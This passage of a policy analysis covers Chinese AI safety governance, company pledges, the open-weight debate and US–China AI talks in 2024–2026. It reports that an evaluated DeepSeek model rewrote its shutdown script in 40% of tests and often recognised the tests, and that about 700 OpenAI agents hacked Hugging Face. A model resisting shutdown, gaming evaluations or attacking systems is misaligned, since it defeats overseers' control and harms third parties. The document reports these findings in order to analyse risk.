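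In February 2026, CAICT released version 2.0 of its benchmark, which added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But its first results of the year dealt with agents that run on phones and other devices, and its plans for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new risks. A few months earlier, according to AI Safety in China, a report from a state think tank had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

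In March 2026 Zhou Bowen became chair of a new AI safety working group at TC260, China's main standards committee for AI safety. At the group's first meeting he proposed that countries explore recognising each other's test results. Those countries would first need to agree on test methods, and to publish more than CAICT does. CnAISDA organised a private discussion of evaluation and standards at WAIC that July, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

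Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published on 26 November 2026, is the most detailed public test of a Chinese company's model so far. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment but had no right to review, revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests for a fee agreed in advance. It compared V4 Pro with its predecessor and with models from Z.ai (Zhipu), Moonshot and OpenAI. It also tested V4 Pro with and without additional guardrails, which are protective layers outside the model.

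The model was less dangerous than the best open-weight and proprietary systems in all five areas tested. It could help people find and exploit software weaknesses but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests. It had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly over long periods.

The results for safeguards were worse. When attackers adapted to the model's defences, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the type of risk. In tests of whether the model would let someone switch it off, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

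The shutdown figures need particular caution because Concordia AI found that the model often recognised this kind of test. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or treat the situation as a game. Concordia AI also worked only through the model's online interface, so it could not examine the model's inner workings.

The company chose and paid its evaluator, as companies do with financial auditors. The fixed fee removed only some of the pressure on the evaluator to please its client. Concordia AI also publishes the paper counts, runs the monitor, co-wrote the Shanghai framework and sells advice on AI safety. Much of what foreigners know about AI safety in China therefore comes from one organisation. A second independent evaluator would be useful even if Concordia AI has made no mistakes.

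### What the companies promised

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. 01.AI and MiniMax joined in 2025. In December 2024, 17 companies signed a separate set of Chinese commitments organised by the industry alliance that CAICT manages.

| | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| **Chinese signatories** | Zhipu, 01.AI, MiniMax | 17 companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent |
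| **Testing** | Assess severe risks throughout a model's life | Test models, including by red-teaming, before release |
| **Limits** | Set thresholds for intolerable risk | No thresholds |
| **If safeguards are not enough** | Do not develop or deploy the model | No duty to stop |
| **Publication** | A safety framework by February 2025 | More openness about models' abilities and limits |
| **Penalties** | None | None |

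The Chinese text covers more companies but commits them to less. It also includes data protection and computer security, which domestic law already required Chinese firms to address. A company could keep all these promises and still release a model it considered extremely dangerous.

The Seoul commitments are stricter, but the Chinese signatories were slow to act on them. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that at least 12 companies had published frontier safety frameworks by November 2025. None of the 12 that outside assessors usually count was Chinese, so Zhipu appears to have missed its deadline by at least nine months.

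In February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed another pledge through the same alliance, this time on agent safety. A few weeks later, the popularity of an agent called OpenClaw led several Chinese government bodies to warn about data leaks and malicious add-ons.

### What the companies did in 2026

The research firm SemiAnalysis checked 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the firm could match safety results to 31 specific models, only nine of which had results by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 of the models. Some companies may have tested privately, and the count gives minor versions the same weight as flagship models, but the pledges of 2024 had clearly not made it normal to publish safety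 results.

Alibaba and DeepSeek also did not answer a 2026 safety survey by the Future of Life Institute, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Neither did the American company xAI or the French company Mistral.

Chinese companies disclosed more in the autumn. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, lists several steps besides DeepSeek's outside test:

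- Tencent published an 81-page account of its Hy4 model, and was the first major Chinese AI company to include third-party evaluations of frontier risks in such a document.
- Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages.
- Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship and kept the more powerful version closed.
- Moonshot reduced the cyberattack abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

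Moonshot's decision to reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability is stronger evidence of concern than a signature, because few companies deliberately make a product worse at something. But the model may still be dangerous.

These steps don't show that the pledges worked. Moonshot isn't known to have signed the Seoul commitments, and DeepSeek commissioned its test nearly two years after signing the Chinese commitments. Both companies had other reasons to act, since foreign customers were asking harder questions and the Chinese government was paying more attention to frontier risks. Thorbecke also pointed to officials' plans for a law covering AI from development to use.

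Chinese regulators still had other priorities. In a 2026 campaign, the internet regulator acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents, mainly over unregistered models, weak content filters, corrupted training data and missing labels. According to the regulator, as quoted by the law firm Merits & Tree, MiniMax now detects and blocks attempts to write viruses and phishing software. This would help against cyber misuse, but it was a small part of a campaign that removed more than six million items of forbidden information.

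### The dispute over open weights

Chinese companies' safeguards matter to people elsewhere because many of their models are open-weight. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin also cites a July 2026 British government estimate that the leading ones were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber abilities.

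Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio argued about the release of open models on a panel in Paris in February 2025. Fu teased Bengio about the International AI Safety Report, whose Chinese version, about 400 pages long, she had not finished. She argued, as she did in an article that month, that problems are easier to find in open models. According to the BBC, Bengio replied that openness also let criminals misuse the technology, but conceded that problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek's model than in ChatGPT.

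Concordia AI's test of DeepSeek supports Bengio's point about misuse. Guardrails restored much of the safety the model lost under attack, but they are separate from the model, so anyone who downloads the weights can run it without them. Users can often remove a model's built-in safeguards too.

That test gives Fu's argument less support, because the evaluators used only an online interface and could examine OpenAI's closed model the same way. Open weights matter more when researchers look inside a model or change it. They also let outsiders run tests without the developer's permission. For example, a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five open-weight models and, according to Thorbecke, found measurable early signs of abilities that could lead to loss of control.

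The argument over open weights continued in the summer of 2026 at a forum Concordia AI held during WAIC in Shanghai. Bengio, Zhou Bowen, Xue Lan, the American scholar Alondra Nelson and the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill discussed it, along with AI that improves itself. By then, Chinese experts had begun to propose limits of their own, which made the debate harder to treat as a contest between Chinese openness and Western caution.

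Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models in a Chinese plan for AI standards. In 2026 Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, proposed a permanent centre to assess the risks of open-source AI. They did not think such models urgently needed regulation yet, but warned that a jump in capabilities could quickly change this. Their strictest category would cover highly capable models that could do serious harm if misused.

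The Chinese government has not settled on a policy for open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not see those models as an unacceptable risk. The releases also benefited Beijing by putting Chinese technology into products around the world and winning goodwill. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* expects that China may introduce different rules for different levels of risk. In October 2026, Concordia AI judged that the country's new export controls on AI did not mean the end of open-weight releases.

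Companies have meanwhile tried several compromises. Zhipu released GLM 5.3 in stages, which gave it a chance to find problems before everyone had the weights, though it could not withdraw a stage once it was released. Moonshot weakened the model itself. Users cannot simply switch that change off, as they can with an outside guardrail, but they could try to train the lost abilities back in. Alibaba kept its strongest model closed, which avoids the problem that released weights cannot be recalled, but gives up the access and outside scrutiny that Fu valued.

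Bengio worries that nobody can control an open-weight model after its release, but many American politicians have a different objection to Chinese ones. In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares them to the telecoms equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which American networks bought because it was cheap and later had to remove at great cost. The committee concludes that China deliberately spreads the models to make other countries dependent on them, and that ordinary tests may miss differences in how they behave. It worries that Beijing might control the models after their release, and its first recommendation is to build an American alternative. That would not solve the problem Bengio describes if the alternative's weights were open too.

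## Chinese experts and the official US–China talks, 2024 to 2026

By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments were known to have held only two official sessions on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and during trade talks in the United States in September 2026. Their presidents had also made a few short commitments. Chinese experts published many proposals around these events. Some resemble what the governments later announced, but it is much harder to show that officials took the ideas from the experts.

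### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The delegations that met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 were badly matched. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China's science, planning, internet and industry agencies played supporting roles. It concludes that Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks, while Beijing saw the talks more as a way to stabilise the whole relationship.

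The American officials raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese officials protested against US technology restrictions and said the UN should be the main forum for governing AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another session.

On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. Members of the CISS–Brookings dialogue had published the same principle that April, though no one has shown that this influenced the agreement. The commitment does not cover AI in early-warning systems or in the analysis that a president would rely on, and neither country can check whether the other is keeping it.

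In its newsletter, Concordia AI credits the Geneva session with producing this statement. That is plausible, since Brookings describes military AI as the focus in Geneva. But the delegations never met again, so officials must have settled the wording through other channels.

### Two years without official talks

The gap in official talks began under Biden, who remained president for eight months after the Geneva meeting, but the change of government in Washington helps explain why it lasted so long. On his first day in office, in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. At the Paris summit three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. China signed the summit's closing declaration, but the United States did not. In July the White House published an AI plan that called for countering Chinese influence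 in international governance bodies.

The Chinese government remained open to talks. Its account of the Trump–Xi meeting in South Korea in October 2025 listed AI among possible areas of cooperation, but no dialogue followed.

Experts kept meeting through the CISS–Brookings dialogue and IDAIS while officials did not meet. Some Chinese experts also argued publicly for official talks. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue* reports that at Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the Track 1 dialogue to resume. The next month, Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference. By May, the *People's Daily* was describing AI safety as a shared challenge for China and the United States, and China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off".

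### The Beijing summit and the experts' proposals

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but gave no agenda. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks. The Chinese government confirmed neither point. The first session took place about 18 weeks later.

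The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University pointed out that trade negotiators, who met regularly, were now coordinating the discussions on AI. It expected them to focus on export controls and model governance. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was not on the first list of business leaders for Trump's trip to Beijing, but he joined the president's plane on the way, which drew more attention to chips.

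Chinese experts published several proposals within four days of each other around the summit. Xiao Qian of CISS called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and wanted the governments to choose narrow subjects where their interests overlapped. She suggested that they exchange methods for evaluating models, run joint or parallel exercises, agree on terms and set up a way to communicate about AI incidents. She worried, among other things, that a government might mistake a malfunction for an attack.

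Her colleague Sun Chenghao proposed building on the nuclear agreement by bringing in Britain, France, Russia and the UN, and by working out more detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks. He thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree which uses were unacceptable. Sun's list of civilian subjects was longer than Xiao's and included AI agents that escape control, terrorist misuse and the effects on employment.

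Cai Cuihong of the Fudan centre put more weight on the terms of cooperation. She wanted both sides to share incident reports, evaluation methods and red-teaming results, but warned that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. She also wanted the talks to stick to high-risk subjects, so that neither government could use safety as an excuse to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange. She argued that developing countries must have a say in any wider system.

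The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, cited the International AI Safety Report in warning that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. It argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective governance, and proposed making AI part of "constructive strategic stability" between them.

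Experts also prepared material for the coming dialogue. In June, Xiao and colleagues published a report on AI in the United States and China, introduced with a reference to the presidents' agreement.

In September, Xiao (2026) expanded her May proposals in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. She wanted the governments to identify critical infrastructure that needed protection and consider voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. A joint technical working group could discuss testing and the responsible release of models. She also asked for safe places for scientists to meet, such as third countries, because many feared that taking part could make later travel harder. She criticised Washington for adding restrictions while asking for cooperation, and said Beijing had left the Americans to shape much of the agenda by not publicly setting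 out a clear one of its own.

### September: AI talks inside trade talks

In *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, Chen (2026) reported on 4 September that officials were preparing the first bilateral talks exclusively on AI since Trump returned to office. The session instead became part of the eighth round of trade consultations, held in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. In *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) named Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng as leading the AI dialogue. The same statement covered tariffs, coal and passenger flights. The ministry called the session the first dialogue, as did Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), although officials had met in Geneva two years earlier.

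Xi's state visit to Washington followed immediately. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' written accounts of the results, which are nearly identical. Both governments say they have established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council expected it "in November". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also gave November.

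The governments' public statements differed more. The White House calls AI "super intelligence". Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that both presidents had accepted the name, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* attributed this claim to the White House alone. The Chinese government's English text still uses "AI".

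Before meeting Xi on 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Justice Department. Hours later Xi stood beside him and said that AI must always remain under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasted Trump's public position with the channel his Treasury secretary was proposing. According to China's account of the meeting, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi proposed working together to prevent the misuse of AI, and Trump supported more dialogue and cooperation.

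### Shenzhen and the November round

After the September session, Bessent said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to Phoenix Television's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). The Chinese commerce ministry set a deadline of the end of November. In late September Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited a source close to the Chinese negotiators in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The source said specific issues had been left for the November meeting because time was short. The account expected officials to discuss how to grade risks, what incidents to report and how to involve more countries.

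Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. He Lifeng attended and Bessent travelled with Trump, so both leaders of the AI dialogue were in the city and may have discussed AI there. But Xinhua's account of the presidents' meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), does not mention a second round of the dialogue. Five days later, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026) appeared on the Chinese news site Caixin with a caption that still described the November session as scheduled. Neither government appears to have announced that the session took place. Officials may have held it privately or merged it with other meetings, but there is no public confirmation that they met the deadline.

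Accounts of what the presidents agreed in Shenzhen also differ. Xinhua reported that Xi called for more coordination to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned against regulation that could slow innovation. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026) that Trump, back in Washington, said he and Xi had agreed to write AI safety rules together. The Chinese account includes no such agreement. Trump's statement does not necessarily contradict his opposition to global rules, since two countries could agree on rules of their own.

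Bessent made a more specific claim in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Such an agreement would go far beyond the nuclear statement of 2024. Beijing has not confirmed it, and the Chinese account of the meeting does not mention it. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) found that neither government had explained how it would work.

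| Date | Confirmed by both governments | Reported by one government |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Talks on AI risks in Geneva | None of importance |
| November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | None of importance |
| May 2026 | Agreement to hold AI talks | US: the talks would focus on non-state actors |
| September 2026 | A dialogue, another exchange in or by November, and an incident channel | US: China accepts the name "super intelligence" |
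| November 2026 | The presidents discussed AI | US: joint safety rules; humans in all military decisions that use AI |

### Proposed and adopted

The table compares the main proposals of 2026 with what the two governments had announced by early December.

| Proposed | By | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way to communicate about AI incidents | Xiao, Cai | A channel, in principle | Rules for using it |
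| Emergency contact points in the relevant agencies | Xiao | None announced | The whole proposal |
| Exchanges on model evaluation | Xiao, Cai | None announced | The whole proposal |
| Scenario exercises | Xiao | None announced | The whole proposal |
| Detailed nuclear rules, extended to other powers | Sun | None confirmed by both sides | The whole proposal |
| Reciprocal talks limited to high-risk subjects | Cai | One senior leader from each country | Written limits on the agenda |
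| A role for developing countries | Cai | None in the bilateral talks | The whole proposal |
| AI as part of "constructive strategic stability" | CICIR | The phrase, for the whole relationship | Specific commitments on AI |

The incident channel is the closest match, but Bessent said that the United States had proposed it. Chinese experts could still have helped, either by persuading Americans in private talks or by making officials in Beijing more willing to accept it. Neither government has credited them. American members of the CISS–Brookings dialogue had also suggested emergency procedures for military AI, and governments have used hotlines for decades, so the idea need not have come from a Chinese academic.

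CICIR may have been explaining a phrase that officials had already chosen. It published its essay on the day Trump arrived, and Xi said in September that he and Trump had agreed in May to build a relationship of "constructive strategic stability". The essay is useful evidence of what Beijing wanted to say, but poor evidence that the institute changed policy.

Yuyuan Tantian gives the most direct evidence that experts and officials were discussing the same problems. The account interviewed a leading participant in the US–China Track 2 talks and its source close to the negotiators. It then asked what counts as a major risk and what model behaviour amounts to serious loss of control. Experts had been working on such definitions for years. The two sides' separate glossaries could give officials a starting point, although nobody has confirmed that the negotiators use them.

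Experts also explained the results to the public. In October, for example, speakers at Brookings discussed practical next steps (*Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, China Daily, 2026). This commentary can keep a proposal under discussion between rounds of talks, but it may make a short official announcement seem more definite than it is.

### How an incident alert might work

According to Sputnik, Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations, an American non-profit, in November that the two countries were building a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious AI incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

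The governments also haven't said what would trigger one. In September Bessent had spoken of incidents that could threaten national security. Sing Tao's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026) gave runaway AI agents as an example of the risks the two countries wanted to address. But the two governments could disagree about whether a particular incident qualifies. In July 2026, for example, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because the agents were American, it would have been up to the United States to warn China under Bessent's description. Officials in Washington could have decided that the attack posed no threat to China, while officials in Beijing might have wanted to know at once in case the agents reached Chinese networks.

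It is also unclear who would send an alert. OpenAI or Hugging Face would probably have known about the attack before the US government did, and someone would have had to tell an official with authority to alert Beijing. Xiao calls this general problem the "expertise-authority gap", because companies and researchers understand frontier AI best but governments manage crises. Her proposed contact points would help only if companies also had a duty to report incidents quickly. Lim and Kok (2026) pointed out in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the plan so far gave companies no role. Wang (2026) wrote in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, that it was still unclear in late September who would receive an alert on the Chinese side.

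An alert would give Chinese officials someone to call and a description of the addresses, software or methods involved, which they could look for on their own networks. But they could not easily confirm that the agents had acted without orders or that OpenAI had stopped them all. They would need company records to do that, and those might reveal trade secrets or weaknesses in American systems. A government could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident.

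Warnings might be more useful when a government knows that its own AI has made a mistake. Wang cites a CNN report that in spring 2026 a US military chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese cargo ship as carrying nuclear components to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst noticed the error. The Pentagon did not comment, and China's Foreign Ministry said it was unaware of the incident. If troops had boarded the ship, a prompt explanation could have helped calm the crisis, but the United States would have had to admit the mistake. It is also unclear whether the channel covers errors by military users as well as models that act on their own.

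Because CNN reported this near miss two days before the New York talks, Wang suggests that it led to the channel. The order of events does not clearly support this, since Reuters had reported the planned talks two weeks before CNN's story and Chinese experts had proposed incident communication in May. American officials may have known about the error since the spring, but neither government has linked it to the channel.

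If criminals used a downloaded copy of a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital, the US government could warn China, but China could not switch off that copy. Yuyuan Tantian lists several unresolved questions: which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what to do if a country fails to comply. Without answers, each government can decide for itself whether to use the channel.

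Earlier crisis lines between the two countries have a poor record. Lim and Kok write that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Sun Chenghao is more hopeful. He told Lim and Kok that the channel could become the first US–China mechanism designed for AI crises, and that the two sides would not need to trust each other first. He said contact points, incident categories and emergency procedures could help officials establish the facts before reacting. This is a reasonable case for a limited channel, but the governments have not yet announced any of these three features.

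### The American case against broad talks

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, is a prominent critic of broad AI talks with China. He worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden and has argued for keeping US export controls on advanced chips. The controls are central to the disagreement. If they help the United States stay ahead, broad talks carry a risk, because Beijing could ask for looser controls in return for safety promises that nobody can verify.

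This concern is more serious in the 2026 dialogue because trade negotiators lead it and, as Roytburg reported, looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in Washington. The Fudan centre had also expected the talks to cover export controls. But Wang reports that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said chip controls were not on the agenda in September. A written list of excluded subjects would reassure critics more than Greer's remark, because the agenda can change between rounds.

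Technical cooperation could also help China catch up. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of using the output of American models to build their own, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. Americans who believe the accusation have reason to be careful about sharing how they test models, because details of a test for dangerous abilities could help a rival measure and improve those abilities.

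Supporters of dialogue reply that a warning about a runaway agent need not reveal how anyone built the model. Chow argued in May that renewed talks would serve American security interests. Some risks also affect the United States whether or not it is ahead in AI. For example, a criminal can use a Chinese open-weight model against an American target. Ending the talks would not remove that danger and would leave Washington with less influence over how Chinese developers handle it.

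Critics can also point to the Geneva talks, where the delegations had different purposes. The only later agreement was a sentence on nuclear weapons that neither country could verify. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' support for the new talks will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies on both sides can evaluate models, set thresholds and act on agreements. But these problems are also reasons to send better-matched teams and meet more often.

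American critics and some Chinese experts are closer on the scope of the talks than the debate suggests. Xiao rejected a sweeping framework, and Cai wanted clear limits. Xiao and Cai differ from the critics mainly on what Washington should do outside the talks. Xiao asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round, whereas supporters of chip controls do not want the schedule of talks to limit when the United States can tighten them. The US agencies accused the six companies five days after Xiao's September article appeared, and the AI session still went ahead twelve days after the accusation.

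Abiri wants the governments to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a system. This would address danger earlier than an incident channel can, but it would require Washington and Beijing to discuss rules for their most valuable companies. Critics of broad talks would probably object more strongly to that than to an emergency telephone line, and Trump's opposition to regulation makes it an unlikely subject for the next round.

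## Explanations of the shift, tested against its timing

Researchers and former officials have offered four explanations for why Chinese engagement moved from ethics principles to catastrophic risk: more capable models, ideas from abroad, China's wish for a say in global rules, and rivalry with the United States. Most accept more than one cause. But each cause should have affected different people at different times, so the dates of the shift help show how much each can explain.

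### Four explanations

In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation from May 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said the Chinese debate had evolved "largely in response to the development of the technology", helped by Chinese groups that kept raising the subject. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group says, more narrowly, that China's leaders paid attention once Chinese models neared the frontier. Singer and colleagues suggest that domestic models might matter more because China blocks many foreign AI products, so a dangerous Chinese model would probably cause China's leaders more trouble at home than a foreign one.

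Singer and colleagues are also the main advocates of the second explanation, that ideas spread through foreign invitations and contacts. They point to the path from the Bletchley summit to CnAISDA, and to the Chinese company commitments that followed those made in Seoul. Jeffrey Ding found similar borrowing in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The Chinese report he translated cites a German cybersecurity centre's work on jailbreaks and Stanford's AI Index. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese literature. This is only weak evidence that the concept came from abroad, since foreign researchers had no agreed definition either. In *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, Geopolitechs also doubts that much of the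 academic debate in China affects policy.

The third explanation is that the state wanted to take part in global discussions. Singer and colleagues think this was the main reason the government backed CnAISDA, whatever the scientists' own motives were. CnAISDA's *AI Security and Safety Commitments* support this reading by calling self-discipline "a critical foundation for gaining the trust of the international community". So does the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of Xi's July 2026 speech, which calls China a "responsible major country" that provides international public goods.

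Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at the National Security Council under Biden, emphasised rivalry in the ChinaTalk conversation. He recalled that Beijing gave American officials "a cold shoulder" when they first proposed talks on AI safety, partly because it resented export controls. It agreed later, after seeing that other countries expected leadership from the two powers and that it would give up little by talking. Rivalry can therefore block contact or encourage it, so the explanation is hard to disprove unless its supporters specify which effect should be stronger at a given time.

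| Explanation | What should have happened | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| More capable models | Concern rises after leaps in capability, and new rules address behaviour that people have observed | Official concern long before Chinese models caught up |
| Ideas from abroad | Scientists with foreign contacts move first and officials follow | Concern starts among people without such contacts |
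| A seat in global governance | Activity peaks around summits and addresses foreigners | Detailed work for Chinese regulators and companies |
| Rivalry with the United States | Official talks stop when relations worsen, and resume when one side fears the other's models | Chinese safety work grows whatever Washington does |

### 2023: warnings before Chinese models caught up

Advances in Chinese models cannot explain the warnings of 2023. Singer and colleagues treat DeepSeek-R1 as the model that confirmed China's global competitiveness, but DeepSeek released it in January 2025, 20 months after the statement on extinction risk. Advances in American models fit the dates much better, because the pause letter appeared within weeks of GPT-4.

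The influence of foreign ideas explains the timing as well as GPT-4 does. Foreign organisations wrote both the letter and the statement, and several of the Chinese signatories already had close contacts abroad. GPT-4 and the invitations to sign arrived in the same spring, so it is impossible to separate their effects by date. The lists of signatories do not help much either, because organisers naturally approached people they knew. Well-connected scientists would have dominated the lists even if GPT-4 had alarmed every AI researcher in China.

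Some evidence from before and after 2023 supports a combination of the two explanations. A small group of Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risk since the late 2010s, so GPT-4 did not create the concern, but it probably made the concern easier to take seriously. Research followed the public warnings. Earlier tests had concentrated on toxicity, bias and forbidden content, but by May 2024 Concordia AI saw Chinese evaluators paying more attention to power-seeking and to chemical and biological misuse.

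By contrast, the wish for a seat in international talks explains the behavior of Chinese officials better than alarm about the models does. China's generative AI rules of July 2023 dealt mainly with political content, and the government made the final version less restrictive than the draft because it wanted economic growth. Three months later, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative and then attended the Bletchley summit. Gewirtz's account of why Beijing agreed to talks with Washington also supports this explanation, though he was on the American side and did not claim to know whether his colleagues had persuaded the Chinese officials or worn them down.

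### The regulator's frameworks, 2024 to 2026

The safety governance frameworks are the best record of how official thinking changed between these moments. The standards committee TC260 has issued one each September under the internet regulator's guidance. Each pairs risks with countermeasures. The frameworks are not binding, but TC260 uses them to plan technical standards.

| Version | Loss of control | Other changes |
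|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 9 September 2024 | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power | First version |
| 2.0, 15 September 2025 | A sudden leap in intelligence could come first; "circuit breakers" for extreme situations | More on open-source models, weapons knowledge and jobs |
| 3.0, 14 September 2026 | AI already shows signs of improving itself; people must always keep control | Cases of models resisting shutdown; cyberattacks that AI agents start themselves; a detailed appendix on agents |

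The framework's first version fits Lu's explanation poorly. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), it was the first Chinese AI safety framework to describe a future loss of control explicitly, and it came out four months before DeepSeek-R1. Officials could have been reacting to American models or borrowing from foreign debates, but Chinese models had not yet made the subject unavoidable.

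The second version fits the technology explanation better. Sheehan and Singer connect it to the spread of open-source models and the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Its countermeasures are also more specific, and include having developers keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the attention to extreme risks one of its most important changes. But when Sheehan asked people involved in the work about these passages, they said the subject was on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought about it.

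All three versions came out during China's annual cybersecurity week, which limits what anyone can infer from their dates. The third appeared ten days before Xi met Trump in Washington, but TC260 would probably have published it that week even without a summit.

### 2025: activity without Washington

Chinese safety work grew in 2025 even as the new administration in Washington played down AI safety, which suggests that it did not depend on American official interest. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that in January one of China's seven top officials warned at Davos against unrestrained competition in AI. CnAISDA followed in February. *AI Safety in China #21* reports that China and Britain held their first government dialogue on AI on 20 May, with the head of the foreign ministry's arms control department leading the Chinese side.

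Rivalry explains the absence of US–China talks but not this growth. The growth is consistent with the explanation based on foreign ideas, because Chinese scientists still had many foreign contacts outside the US government and now also had Chinese institutions in which to promote those ideas.

The wish for a role in international AI governance and the effect of better models are harder to separate. DeepSeek released R1 in the same month that Trump revoked Biden's AI order. R1 gave Chinese leaders a powerful domestic model to worry about, while the revocation left an opening in international governance. A rise in activity over the following months could be a response to either.

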